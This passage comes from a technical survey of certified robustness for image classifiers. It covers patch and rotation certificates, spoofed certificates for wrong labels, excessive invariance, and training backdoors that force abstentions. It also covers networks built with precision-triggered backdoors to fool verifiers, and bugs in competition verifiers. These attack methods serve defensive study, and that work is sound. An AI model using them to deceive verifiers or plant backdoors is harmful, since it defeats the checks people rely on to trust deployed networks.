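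The guarantee also depends on the size and number of patches. *PatchDEMUX* (2025), which extends the method to pictures with several labels, treats patch size as a security parameter because larger patches need larger masks. The usual guarantee covers one square patch, but Eykholt and colleagues put several stickers on their stop sign. Xiang and colleagues also analyse two patches and other shapes, but the number of checks grows quickly. The road-sign defence has 36 masks, so it checks 666 combinations of one or two. A direct extension to two patches would need to check 66,711 combinations of up to four masks, and the network would have to recognise the sign under all of them.

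CertMask is meant to avoid the second round of masking, and Lyu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 75.5% on ImageNet for a 2% patch. Their masks hide every possible patch in six copies of the image. If the labels disagree, the method returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. The 75.5% needs caution because their four theorems concern where to put the masks and do not prove that this vote returns the correct label. Suppose one copy in which the patch is visible also gets the correct label, and all the other such copies get the same wrong label. The correct label then appears seven times, and the method returns the wrong one. Xiang and colleagues added their second round because an attacker can control the labels of copies in which the patch is visible. Until someone proves that the vote is safe, the 62.1% is the better supported figure.

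Other methods guarantee only that a patch will be detected, so an attacker can still make the system refuse to answer. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) tentatively claims to describe the first actual patch attacks on such certified detectors.

### Rotation, camera movement and edits

A rotated picture can be far from the original in every ℓp norm, but a single number, the angle, describes the change. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, explain that researchers therefore put the norm ball around the angle instead of the pixels. Scaling works the same way, with the picture's size in place of the angle.

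Norm-ball methods can help prove that a label stays the same when a picture is rotated. Rotating a 224 × 224 picture by one degree moves its corners by almost three pixels. A verifier can divide the angles from −1° to 1° into 200 steps of 0.01°. Within a step, the corners move by less than 0.03 of a pixel, so even a pixel value next to a sharp edge changes by only about seven grey levels. For each step, the verifier bounds every pixel value and passes the bounds through the network as it would for an ℓ∞ ball. If all 200 proofs succeed, the label is the same at every angle in the range.

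The certificate covers rotations computed from a flat image. Twisting a real sign on its pole also reveals new background and changes how the sign catches the light, so the certificate doesn't cover it. An attack that combines a rotation with a sticker is also outside the certified set.

Certificates for camera movement address part of this. They start from a three-dimensional model of the scene, calculate what the camera would see from each position, and guarantee the same label for every position in a given range. MetaRoom, a set of verification problems of this kind, uses a radius of 10⁻⁵ metres, a hundredth of a millimetre. A car at 50 km/h covers that distance in less than a millionth of a second. Covering one metre of travel would take 50,000 successful certificates end to end.

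For text and computer files, edit distance is often a better measure than an ℓp norm. It counts the insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one sequence into another. Inserting one byte at the start of a file has an edit distance of 1, but it shifts every later byte, so a position-by-position comparison finds changes almost everywhere. An edit-distance certificate guarantees that no file within a stated number of edits of the original gets a different label. Cullen and colleagues mention such certificates as one way to move beyond ℓp norms.

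A certificate that rules out attacks changing a few bytes of malware does not cover an attacker who re-encrypts the whole program. Re-encryption changes nearly every byte but not what the program does, and Gilmer and colleagues note that sophisticated malware authors already do it.

### Changes produced by a generative model

Nobody has a formula for fog or for a dirty lens. One can instead train a generative model, a network G that turns a short list of numbers z, called a code, into a picture. If changing the code makes the picture foggier, a ball of codes stands for a range of fog. The certificate then establishes that

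for every z′ with ‖z′ − z‖ ≤ ε, f(G(z′)) = f(G(z)).

The verifier treats G and the classifier f as one network and uses the methods described earlier. The proof can be sound, but it covers only the pictures that G produces from codes in the ball. A photograph of real fog is covered only if one of those codes produces exactly that photograph. This will almost never happen, because the code has ten numbers and the picture has 150,528.

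A radius in code space is meaningless without evidence of what the generator G can produce. If G returns the same picture for every code, the certificate holds at any radius but proves nothing about fog. Rebuilding G so that a code has to change ten times as much to produce the same effect makes the certified radius ten times larger without changing the set of pictures it covers.

A small norm ball around every picture G generates could cover real photographs that are close to one of them. Choosing its size requires measuring how close real photographs come, and a test set can only suggest how close future photographs of fog will be. An attacker also does not have to produce anything resembling G's output. A second network could judge whether two pictures look alike, but Mangal and colleagues warn that an attacker might fool both networks at once.

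### The case for norm balls

Critics say that the norm ball is too small, because real attackers make larger changes, and that it also assumes too much control, because few attackers can set every pixel as they please. Mangal and colleagues reply that robustness in a norm ball is a minimum requirement for using a network where security is critical, and that proof ends the cycle of new attacks and new defenses.

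The minimum requirement makes sense when the attacker controls the file. A person who uploads a picture to a content filter can make any change to the picture, however small. If tiny changes defeat the filter, this person can defeat it, even if it is robust to larger changes elsewhere.

The argument is less convincing for road signs. Someone with a sticker cannot raise one pixel in a car's camera by three levels and lower the next by five. Almost none of the changes this attacker can make lie inside the norm ball, so robustness to stickers does not require robustness in the norm. PatchCleanser, for example, certifies pictures against patches using ordinary classifiers not made robust in any norm. Requiring norm robustness for deployment would also exclude nearly every network, since even those trained for certification in the previous section fail to give a correct certified answer for many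 pictures.

Mangal and colleagues add that similarity in meaning has no formal definition, so a proof has to use some simpler set. This is true, but the set need not be a norm ball. Sets defined by patches, angles or edit distances are just as exact, and in some cases they are much closer to what an attacker can do. The rotation example supports their claim that these other certificates build on methods developed for norm balls. They also cite studies in which training for norm-ball robustness improved robustness to other changes. Those gains are welcome, but they are measured rather than guaranteed.

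The claim that proof ends the contest between attackers and defenders rests on a theorem. If a network has a certified accuracy of 60% at radius ε over the whole distribution its pictures are drawn from, no attacker who changes those pictures by at most ε can push its accuracy below 60%. The network gives a certified picture the same label after any such change, so its answer stays correct as long as the correct label also stays the same. The theorem therefore assumes that no change of up to ε alters what a picture shows, and that pictures with different correct labels are at least 2ε apart. Both assumptions are reasonable when ε is small.

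The certificate rules out every successful attack within the ball, which is a real advance on the defences that Athalye and colleagues broke. But the theorem covers only attackers who stay within the ball, and the road tests show that attackers have other options. They can use a sticker against a norm-ball certificate and two stickers against a certificate for one. Against either certificate, they can hang a printed image where there is no sign.

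## Whether a certified answer is a correct answer

Researchers measure certified accuracy on unaltered pictures labelled by people. A deployed system receives a picture whose correct label and history are unknown, and the verifier centres the ball on that picture. If an attacker has already altered it, the certificate covers the ball around the altered copy.

*When to Trust AI* (2023), an overview of certification, defines local robustness for a labelled input, so every picture in the ball around it must get the true label. When the network is in use, nobody can supply that label, so the verifier must use the network's own answer instead. The certificate then proves only that the network gives the same answer throughout the ball, and that answer may be wrong.

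The first theorem in Cullen and colleagues' 2025 paper is about the gap between certified and correct answers. Their example of a classifier that gives every picture the same label is enough to prove that a certificate does not imply a correct answer. A better verifier would not help, because a verifier uses only the network and the picture it receives. Its result cannot depend on what the picture originally showed or who has handled it since.

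The problem is easy to miss in test results because the people who compute them know the labels. An operator sees only whether a picture has a certificate, and so needs to know how many certified answers are right. In the ImageNet test by Zargarbashi and colleagues, full smoothing certified 70% of the pictures, but only 56% of all pictures were both certified and correctly labelled. One certified answer in five was therefore wrong, with no attacker involved. This error rate can't be worked out from certified accuracy alone, which would also have been 56% if the classifier had certified only the pictures it labelled correctly, or if it had certified every picture and mislabelled 44% of them.

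### Certificates for wrong answers

An attacker can raise this rate well above one in five. In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for altered pictures that look natural but get a wrong label and a large certificate for that label. They call such a certificate spoofed.

A simple adversarial example tends to get a weak certificate or none, because many pictures near it still get the original label. To spoof a certificate, the attacker has to find a picture surrounded by others that also get the wrong label. Ghiasi and colleagues therefore allowed changes much larger than the certified radius, but kept them hard to notice by making them smooth and avoiding strong shifts in colour.

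They first attacked classifiers that use randomized smoothing. The table gives the average certified ℓ2 radius for unaltered pictures and for the attack pictures at each noise level σ.

| Data | σ | Unaltered pictures | Attack pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
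| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

On CIFAR-10, the attack pictures had larger radii on average than the genuine ones at every noise level. Ghiasi and colleagues say this of their results in general, but their ImageNet figures support it only at σ = 0.25, and barely there. At the two higher noise levels, the attack pictures' radii were almost 40% smaller than the genuine ones'. To save computation, they tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels for each ImageNet picture, so a longer search might have found larger radii.

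The less restricted version of the attack succeeded on every picture for which the classifier did not abstain, and a version limited to making pixels lighter or darker succeeded on 98.5%.

Deterministic certificates have the same weakness, so the small failure probability of smoothing does not explain these results. Ghiasi and colleagues also attacked 17 CIFAR-10 networks that other researchers had trained with interval bounds for an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. An average of about 33% of the attack pictures received a certificate for a wrong label, compared with 28% to 29% of the unaltered pictures that received one for the right label.

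In *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) asked whether the changes had to be so large. They confined each change to the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier, and followed the outlines of the objects there. For each defence and noise level, they took 100 ImageNet pictures that the classifier had labelled correctly and allowed changes of ℓ2 size 2 to 10. Their attacker knows the whole network and the noise level.

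One picture had a certified radius of 0.40 before the attack and, after a change of size 4, a radius of 1.23 for a wrong label. The 2020 attack changed the same picture by 13.28 and reached a radius of 1.14. The extended version of *Certified but Fooled!* (2025) lists 1,000 noisy copies per certificate. With that many copies, the largest possible radius at σ = 0.5 is 1.23, which requires every copy to get the same label. If the certificate for this picture used these settings, all 1,000 copies got the same wrong label.

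A change of size 4 looks small. Spread evenly over a 224 × 224 picture, it shifts each colour value by less than three grey levels. If it is confined to a tenth of the picture, it shifts each value there by about eight levels.

Forcing one particular wrong label is harder than causing an error of any kind. Against a defence that averages the scores of three networks, more than 80% of targeted attacks at σ = 0.25 still produced a certificate for the chosen label, compared with just over 20% for the 2020 attack. Success rates fell at higher noise. When any wrong label would do, the rate at σ = 0.25 was close to 100%. However, in the extended version, such an attack succeeds whenever the picture is no longer certified with its original label. This may include abstentions, so the targeted figure is better evidence of spoofing.

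Vo and colleagues judge the most effective defence to be DensePure, which puts a diffusion denoiser in front of a large classifier. At σ = 0.25, the untargeted attack still succeeded against it on 30% to 100% of the pictures, depending on the size of the change. The researchers also asked online workers to compare pictures from the two attacks, and the workers found those from the new attack more natural 58% to 74% of the time. The workers did not compare them with the originals, so this result does not establish that people would overlook the changes.

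### Why the certificates are still true

Suppose the network gives an original picture x the label B, and an attacker changes x into z, which has a certificate for label A with radius r. The network gives every picture within r of z the label A, so x must be more than r away from z. If x also has a certificate, with radius s, the ball of radius s around x cannot overlap the ball of radius r around z, so the attacker must have moved the picture by at least r + s.

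In the example from Vo and colleagues, r is 1.23 and s is 0.40, so the theorem rules out any spoofing change smaller than 1.63. The attacker's change had size 4. The certificates correctly guarantee that no change of up to 0.40 alters the label of x and that all inputs near z get the same wrong label as z. Both papers state that the certificates remain correct. Spoofing is possible because changes larger than the certified radii can still look natural.

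The attacks refute a different claim, which often appears alongside the correct one. Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021), in *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, write that a certificate at run time "can guarantee that the input was not manipulated by an attacker". No certificate can guarantee this, even for tiny manipulations. If someone changes one pixel by one level in a picture with a large certified radius, the altered picture will almost always get a certificate too. A certificate can at most show that a manipulation of limited size did not affect the answer.

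### When the correct label changes inside the ball

So far the answer was wrong at the centre of the ball. It can also be right at the centre and wrong elsewhere in the ball, if the ball is large enough to contain pictures of something else. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, distinguish two kinds of failure:

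- Excessive sensitivity: a small change leaves the correct label as it was, but the network's answer changes. This is the usual adversarial example.
- Excessive invariance: a small change gives the picture a new correct label, but the network's answer stays the same.

A certificate rules out excessive sensitivity inside its ball, but it guarantees excessive invariance wherever the correct label changes there.

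Tramèr and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in white on black. Other researchers had trained a network with a certified accuracy of 87% at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.4, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. This unusually large radius lets an attacker fade a white stroke to 0.6 and draw a new stroke by raising parts of the black background to 0.4.

For each of 100 test digits, a program searched for the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and changed the original to resemble it as much as the radius allowed. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand under the same kind of limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. At a radius of 0.4, at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label for 37% of the program's digits and for 88% of the handmade ones. For the unaltered digits,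 everyone agreed on 98 out of 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

On the program's 100 digits, the certified network gave the original label 96% of the time, as expected from its certificates, but agreed with the people only 63% of the time. On the 50 handmade digits, it agreed with them 12% of the time, close to the 10% that random guessing would give.

The proof of 87% is valid, but it assumes the original label is correct for every picture in the ball, and people disagreed with that assumption. The person who altered the digits by hand was looking for the worst cases, so 12% does not describe ordinary use, but a guarantee against all attackers has to hold in those cases too.

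A network with this fault can still score well in tests, because the test digits are all tidy. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of counting the pixels brighter than mid-grey. In MNIST, this count helps predict whether a digit is an 8. Changing pixels by 0.4 cannot alter the count, because a black pixel stays below one half and a white one stays above. A network trained for a large radius benefits from relying on such features, although they have little to do with the shape of an 8.

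Training for robustness made the fault worse. At a radius of 0.3, people gave a new label to about twenty of the program's digits. An ordinary network agreed with the new label on a third of these, and a network adversarially trained for that radius agreed on none. Rotating and shifting the training digits reduced the fault, but the networks trained for large radii still did worse than an undefended one.

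A measure of distance that always put two pictures with the same correct label closer together than two with different labels would avoid both failures of the norm. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a measure is as hard as classifying perfectly. Anyone who had it could label any new picture correctly by keeping one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the nearest one.

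For photographs, excessive invariance is less of a concern at the radii that researchers can certify today. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple and a hermit crab with a strawberry, and the changes had ℓ2 sizes of 19 and 22, while the largest ImageNet radius in the results above was 3. For CIFAR-10, Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which ℓ∞ changes of 25/255, about three times the usual 8/255, reliably misled people. The risk is greater at larger radii, and when the object is small or one symbol decides the meaning, as on a distant speed-limit sign. A larger certified radius is therefore an improvement only up to the point where the correct label can change.

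### What a certificate supports in use

A deployer can still use a certificate to establish that an attacker has not affected the answer. Mangal and colleagues consider a system that checks every picture it receives at radius ε, and an attacker who changes the original by at most ε. They prove that if the check succeeds, the original lies inside the certified ball around the received picture, so both pictures get the same answer. With smoothing, this holds except for the small chance of a false certificate.

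The system's answer is therefore as good as its answer to the original picture would have been. How often that answer is right depends on the network's accuracy on unaltered pictures. If the attacker's changes are too small to alter the correct label, the system acts on a wrong label no more often than the network mislabels unaltered pictures.

The error rate among the answers the system acts on can be higher, because the attacker may be able to remove certificates from correct answers. For example, the ImageNet classifier from Hedayatnia and colleagues with σ = 0.5 gets at most 21% of unaltered pictures wrong. If the attacker's change to each picture has an ℓ2 size of at most 0.5, at least 64% of pictures are sure to keep a correct certificate of radius 0.5. If the attacker removed the certificates from all the other correct answers and every wrong answer had one, 21 out of 85 certified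 answers would be wrong, or about a quarter.

The guarantee also requires a radius at least as large as the attacker's change. To rule out the changes of size 4 in the ghost-certificate experiments, the system would have to accept only pictures with a radius of 4 or more. With 100,000 noisy copies, the radius can be at most 3.8σ, so σ would have to exceed 1 and almost every copy would have to agree. Hedayatnia and colleagues certified only 29% of pictures at a radius of 3 with σ = 1, so such a system would reject most of its input.

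The deployer should therefore choose the radius before any pictures arrive, based on what an attacker can do. Without a limit on the attacker, a certificate's size is not evidence that the answer is correct, because spoofed certificates can be larger than genuine ones.

### What a missing certificate means

A picture may lack a certificate because the verifier was too coarse or ran out of time, because an unaltered picture lies near the boundary between two labels, or because someone has altered the picture. The operator usually cannot tell which. The network's answer may well be right even without a certificate. The standard CIFAR-10 network that Kaulen trained for 8/255 was correct on at least a third of the test pictures that had no certificate.

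Part of this uncertainty comes from the verifier, and *A Cascade of Checkers for Run-time Certification of Local Robustness* (2022) proposes a way to remove that part. Its system runs fast, approximate checks on the network and uses an exact check to avoid needless alarms. This is sound because every check concerns the same network, but the exact check may be too slow for a system in use.

Leino, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks*, show that even an exact check needlessly rejects some correct answers, and that an attacker can cause these rejections deliberately. For example, the two-neuron network from the section on bounding neurons outputs A at (0.5, 0.3), where its exact ℓ∞ radius is 0.15. Suppose A is correct, the system requires a radius of 0.1, and the attacker can change each number by at most 0.1. No such change can produce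 a wrong answer, but the attacker can lower the second number to 0.2. The network still outputs A there, but the exact radius is only 0.05, so the system rejects the correct answer.

The verifier's result is correct here. The system is meant to determine whether the original was safe from the attacker, but it can only check the surroundings of the picture it received. The original would need a radius of 0.2, twice the required radius, but it has only 0.15.

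In Vo and colleagues' targeted attacks, the classifier sometimes abstained, giving neither the old label nor the new one. A single smoothed network with σ = 0.5 abstained on 84% of the pictures when the changes had ℓ2 size 2, and on 38% to 68% when they were larger. At the other noise levels, the rate ranged from 2% to 45%. These attacks were trying to spoof certificates, so an attacker who only wanted abstentions might cause more. *Et Tu Certifications* (Cullen, Liu and colleagues, 2024) showed that attackers can also use the certificates a system publishes to find smaller successful changes.

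The consequences of an abstention depend on the fallback, which is whatever the system does instead of using the network's answer. A spam filter can hold a message for a person to read. If it normally holds 1% of messages and an attacker makes it hold all of them, the staff have a hundred times as much to read. A car approaching a junction can't wait for a person to decide. Lorenz and colleagues conclude that when time or money is limited, constant use of the fallback makes the system either less reliable or less available.

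They also showed that an attacker can prepare such an overload during training. The attacker plants a backdoor, a hidden response to a special pattern, by supplying a finished network or by adding examples to someone else's training data. The network performs normally in evaluation, but when the pattern appears in an input, the verifier can no longer prove robustness and the system abstains. With 1% of the training data poisoned, the share of inputs with a certificate fell by up to 95 percentage points. The remaining certificates are still true, but the certified accuracy measured before deployment no longer describes the system.

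Using a second certified network as a fallback when the first cannot certify its answer can invalidate the guarantee. Suppose the first network labels a picture A without a certificate, so the system runs the second network, which certifies the label B. An attacker then changes the picture slightly, to a point where the first network can certify A. The system returns A without running the second network, although the change was within the radius that the second network had certified for B. Each network's certificates are true, but the combined system's answer has changed within a certified radius. *On the Perils of Cascading Robust Classifiers* (Mangal et al., 2023) describes an attack on such combinations. One of them was supposedly certified as robust and accurate on 97% of the test set, and the attack reduced its accuracy to 11%.

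## Whether the verified network is the one that runs

The certificates discussed so far describe a network as a function of real numbers. A car or a phone runs the network as a program that rounds most of its results to a fixed number of digits, so it computes a slightly different function. The verifier is also a program, so it can round too, and it can have bugs. A certificate supports a claim about a product only if the verifier was right about the function and the product computes nearly the same one.

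### Rounding and the order of addition

Most networks run in floating-point arithmetic, which stores a number as a limited string of binary digits and a power of two, much like scientific notation. Single precision keeps 24 significant binary digits and double precision keeps 53. Single precision can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216) exactly, but the next number it can represent is 2²⁴ + 2.

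Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the effect of rounding with the sum 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴. In single precision, the computer rounds 2²⁴ + 1 to 2²⁴, subtracts 2²⁴ and gets 0. Double precision gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts 2²⁴ before adding 1, so the result depends on the order of operations, which it would not with real numbers.

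A neuron often adds hundreds or thousands of products, and parallel processors can add them in many different orders. The order depends on the processor, the software library and how many pictures the program handles at once. On some systems it changes from run to run.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

Szász and colleagues call a verifier theoretically sound if its limits always contain the result of exact arithmetic, and practically sound if they contain every result the deployed network can produce on real hardware. Careful verifiers round every lower limit down and every upper limit up, which makes them theoretically sound but does not guarantee practical soundness.

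Suppose a neuron computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ in single precision. Interval arithmetic that works from left to right gets 2, then 2²⁴ + 2, then 2. None of these results needs rounding, so both limits equal the exact answer, 2. But a device that starts with 2²⁴ and adds the ones separately rounds each sum back to 2²⁴. It ends with 0, which is outside the limits.

If the verifier follows the device's order of operations, it has to round. The sum 2²⁴ + 1 lies between 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2. Adding the second 1 raises the upper limit to 2²⁴ + 4, and the final subtraction leaves limits of 0 and 4. This interval contains both the exact answer and the device's answer. Szász and colleagues proved that interval arithmetic is practically sound whenever it follows the device's order.

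When the order is unknown or varies, the verifier can get a safe lower limit from the order that gives the smallest result and a safe upper limit from the order that gives the largest. Finding these orders seems to be hard. Sorting the numbers from largest to smallest does not always work. A closely related problem is known to be NP-hard, and Szász and colleagues suspect that the general problem is too.

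Linear relaxation has the same weakness because it reduces to interval arithmetic when a neuron's inputs are constants. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic does not help, since it would still analyse the exact network rather than the one on the device.

### Networks built to deceive verifiers

An attacker can exploit this difference. Szász and colleagues took a network that other researchers had trained to recognise handwritten digits robustly, and added neurons that detect how the machine does its arithmetic. The output of one neuron, which computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, switches the network between normal behaviour and wrong answers. The altered network labelled 98.11% of the test digits correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision. The machine's arithmetic triggers this backdoor, instead of the usual pattern in the picture, so a tester who uses different arithmetic from the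 product will not find it with any picture.

Other added neurons detect the order in which numbers are summed. On one graphics processor, a network with such a neuron scored 0.11% when it received pictures one at a time and 98.11% when it received them ten at a time.

The researchers then ran ten configurations of well-known verifiers, including several from the CROWN family, on 100 digits for each kind of network. A practically sound verifier would certify none of these digits. In the table, ω stands for a number so large that adding 1 does not change it.

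| Sum computed by the added neuron | Exact value | Configurations that missed the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| ω + 1 − ω | 1 | 10 of 10 |
| ω in four parts, 1, −ω in four parts, all repeated 15 times | 15 | 0 of 10 |
| 512 equal numbers that total 2, then ω − ω | 2 | 6 of 10 |
| 512 ones, then ω − ω | 512 | 10 of 10 |

All ten verifiers detected the fault in the second network because it occurs even in exact arithmetic. Four also succeeded on the third network, which Szász and colleagues attribute to luck because nothing in those verifiers' methods guarantees success.

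The first row is the strongest evidence. Nine of the ten configurations calculated in double precision, and their certificates were true of the exact network but false of the same network on a single-precision device. The last row is weaker because the verifiers did not account for an order of operations that a device could use, but nobody observed a device using it, and the network behaved normally in all eight environments tested.

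These networks were designed to deceive, which requires an attacker to choose their weights. The danger is greatest for a buyer who gets both a network and its certificate from an untrustworthy source. The results do not show that ordinary networks change their answers in this way.

### Rounding in ordinary networks

In an ordinary network, rounding errors are usually far smaller than the margin. For the two-neuron network described earlier, the smallest margin within a radius of 0.12 is 0.06. Rounding a number between 1 and 2 to single precision changes it by at most 0.00000006, so the errors from that network's few operations cannot add up to the margin, whatever order the operations run in. Rounding is a risk at the edge of the largest certifiable ball, where the margin is close to zero.

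Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, looked for errors at that edge in classifiers that nobody had tampered with. Their attack works as follows:

1. Find the direction in which the label changes soonest. For a ReLU network, they get it from the linear formula that the network follows near the input.
2. Move the input in that direction by the full certified radius.
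3. Try many neighbouring floating-point values, looking for one that changes the label without exceeding the radius.

Standard attacks miss these inputs because the change may be shorter than the radius only in the thirteenth decimal place.

The attack succeeded on more than 50% of inputs for random linear classifiers, up to 23% for a linear classifier of handwritten digits, and up to 15% for a neural network whose radii came from a well-known verifier. All three rates would be zero if the certificates were sound. These rates rely on a floating-point calculation of the change's length, which may come out too low. When Jin and colleagues required the true length to be within the radius, the rates were lower but still above zero.

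An attacker gains almost nothing from a change that is a trillionth shorter than expected, so most of these failures would not matter for a road sign, but they do matter if someone treats the radius as an exact limit. The errors that the attack exploited ranged from about 10⁻¹³ to 10³, so subtracting a small safety allowance from every radius is unreliable. Some attacks still worked after Jin and colleagues had subtracted 0.1.

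Their remedy is rounded interval arithmetic. The program calculates lower and upper bounds on the radius, rounds them outwards at every step and reports the lower bound, so it cannot overstate the radius of the exact network. This does not cover a device that adds in a different order, because rounding can make the result of a sum such as 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ depend on the order. Szász and colleagues cite Shanmugavelu and others, who produced adversarial inputs by changing only the order of operations.

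### Faults in a certifier

A certifier can also be badly wrong about the exact network. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, examined a program that Klas Leino and others had published for networks with limited sensitivity. It calculates a Lipschitz constant from the weights and compares the margin with the most that an attacker could remove. They found three faults:

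- The program calculated far too small a constant for some networks with small weights.
- It certified any input that gave every label the same score, at any radius. Such an input lies on a boundary between labels, so its true radius is zero. An attacker who knows the network can search for one.
- It rounded the constant to zero when the weights were extremely small, which made inputs look robust at any radius.

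To exploit the first fault, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary network on MNIST digits, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. These changes cancel, so the network behaves essentially as before. The program reported that 98.42% of the 10,000 test digits were correctly labelled and certified at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, but they found successful attacks within that radius on 8,682 of those digits. Someone could publish such a network online, and anyone who checked it with this program would get the same false certificates.

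The program also had a weakness that debugging could not fix. It used power iteration to estimate how far each layer's matrix can stretch a list of numbers. This method applies the matrix repeatedly to a starting list and measures the stretch. For a matrix that multiplies the first of two numbers by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, the largest stretch is 3. Starting from (1, 1), the first two estimates are 2.236 and 2.984. They approach 3 from below, so stopping early makes the constant too small and the radius too large. Starting from (0, 1), the estimate stays at 1. Brau and colleagues describe a layer design that relies on the same method to keep its constant at 1.

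Tobler and colleagues replaced it with Gram iteration, which approaches the answer from above. For the same matrix, its first three estimates are 3.162, 3.009 and 3.0001. Their certifier calculates with exact fractions. They wrote it in Dafny, a programming language with a tool that checks whether code meets a mathematical specification, in this case that every certified output is robust. For one MNIST network at a radius of 0.3, their program certified 95.74% of the test digits, almost as many as the 95.76% certified by the unverified program.

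The new certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms, and it takes hours to compute the Lipschitz bounds for a CIFAR-10 network with 57.7% accuracy on unperturbed images. The Dafny proof assumes several standard mathematical facts. It also assumes that the scores passed to the certifier are exactly what the network computes in real arithmetic, which is not guaranteed on a device that rounds.

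### Wrong answers in the verification competition

Verifiers sometimes return incorrect results. In the regular track of VNN-COMP 2026, the annual competition for verifiers, Ladner and colleagues counted 955 incorrect results for Agate, 94 for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, 14 for SuperSimple, 10 for ACT, 2 for SobolBox, and 1 each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. The other five programs had none.

The count includes both false proofs and cases in which a program reported a violation but gave no valid counterexample, and Ladner and colleagues do not separate the two. Agate's developer blames part of its poor result on a last-minute bug that invalidated its counterexamples. A user can catch an invalid counterexample by running the network on it. Most of the errors by NeuralSAT (86) and nnenum (54) came from a single set of problems about classifying sentences, so the totals are a poor guide to how these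 programs perform on other problems.

The count can also miss false proofs, because a program loses points for one only if somebody has a counterexample. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from 2023 in which a program called Marabou reported proofs for an entire set of vision transformer problems. The results later turned out to be unsound because of the way Marabou used an external solver. In 2026, ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems in the vision transformer set, while α,β-CROWN proved 123 and Vibecheck 111. ACT's proofs may all be correct, but the people who proposed the set had removed most of the images for which counterexamples exist, and they warn that the set may not reveal unsound verifiers.

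SobolBox estimates the range of a network's outputs from samples, and its developer describes its "verified" answers as "high-confidence but unsound". The organisers still counted 204 of them as correct.

Rounding complicates the counterexamples as well. Earlier competitions accepted a counterexample that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance. This could make two contradictory answers both correct, with one program proving the original property and another finding a violation just outside the permitted inputs. The 2026 rules require the input to meet the specification exactly. The organisers then run the network in a fixed software environment:

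- If the output violates the property exactly, the counterexample counts and overrules any program that reported a proof.
- If the output violates the property only when they allow an error of up to 0.0001, the program gets full points, but its answer cannot be used against a rival's proof.

Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. The reference run also rounds, so it could count an input very close to the boundary as a violation even though the exact network satisfies the property. Fixing the environment makes the ruling repeatable, but the ruling may still be wrong for other machines.

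### Test problems with known answers

Developers can look for false proofs by running verifiers on problems whose answers they already know. Zhou and colleagues built 26 networks with 206 hidden counterexamples. For each counterexample, they picked a random altered copy of an input and trained the network to mislabel it by a small margin, while using adversarial training to make the network resist attacks everywhere else. Hiding the counterexamples matters because most verifiers begin with a quick attack. If that attack succeeds, the part of the program that constructs proofs never runs, so it isn't tested.

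The SoundnessBench problems exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT. In the 2025 competition, every problem in the set had a counterexample, so any reported proof probably came from a bug, as Kaulen and colleagues noted. The 2026 set also includes problems on which the property holds. α,β-CROWN, whose developers proposed the set, answered all 60 problems and got one wrong. NeuralSAT got eight wrong.

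Another set of tests, SAT ReLU, consists of networks built from logical formulas with known answers, much like those Katz and colleagues used to prove that verification is NP-complete. Half of the 100 formulas can be satisfied. Four programs answered all 100 correctly, while SuperSimple had 14 incorrect results. Such tests can reveal a fault in a program but, like attacks on a classifier, cannot prove that there is none.

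This limit applies to Vibecheck, the runner-up that its developers wrote in two months with Claude Code. It scored 2,278.6 points to α,β-CROWN's 2,344.0, and its lack of incorrect results is good evidence against frequent errors. But of its 3,108 correct answers, only the 1,161 counterexamples could be checked by running the network. The other 1,947 are reported proofs. α,β-CROWN reported proofs for most of the same problems, which makes them more credible, though both programs combine linear relaxation with branch-and-bound and could share a mistake. If AI makes verifiers this quick to write, users will increasingly rely on code that few people have read and have more reason to want proofs they can check separately.

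### Checking the proof instead of the verifier

A verifier can supply such a proof by recording the steps that led to its answer. For the two-neuron network at a radius of 0.14, the record would contain the two cases of the branch-and-bound proof, with the second neuron active or inactive, and their lower limits on the margin, 0.02 and 0.22. A separate checker uses exact fractions to confirm that the two cases cover every input and that the arithmetic is right. If the checker accepts the record, the proof does not depend on how the verifier found the cases or whether its code has bugs.

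The checker can be much simpler than the verifier, so it is a more realistic target for the kind of formal verification that Tobler and colleagues carried out. But a proof can become enormous, because the number of cases can double each time the verifier splits a neuron. Zhou and colleagues add that proof-producing verifiers are each tied to one underlying program and cannot check the answers of most others. Ladner and colleagues describe compulsory proofs as a longer-term goal for the competition, which for now requires evidence only for violations. They cite growing research on such proofs, including work by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer on generating and checking them.

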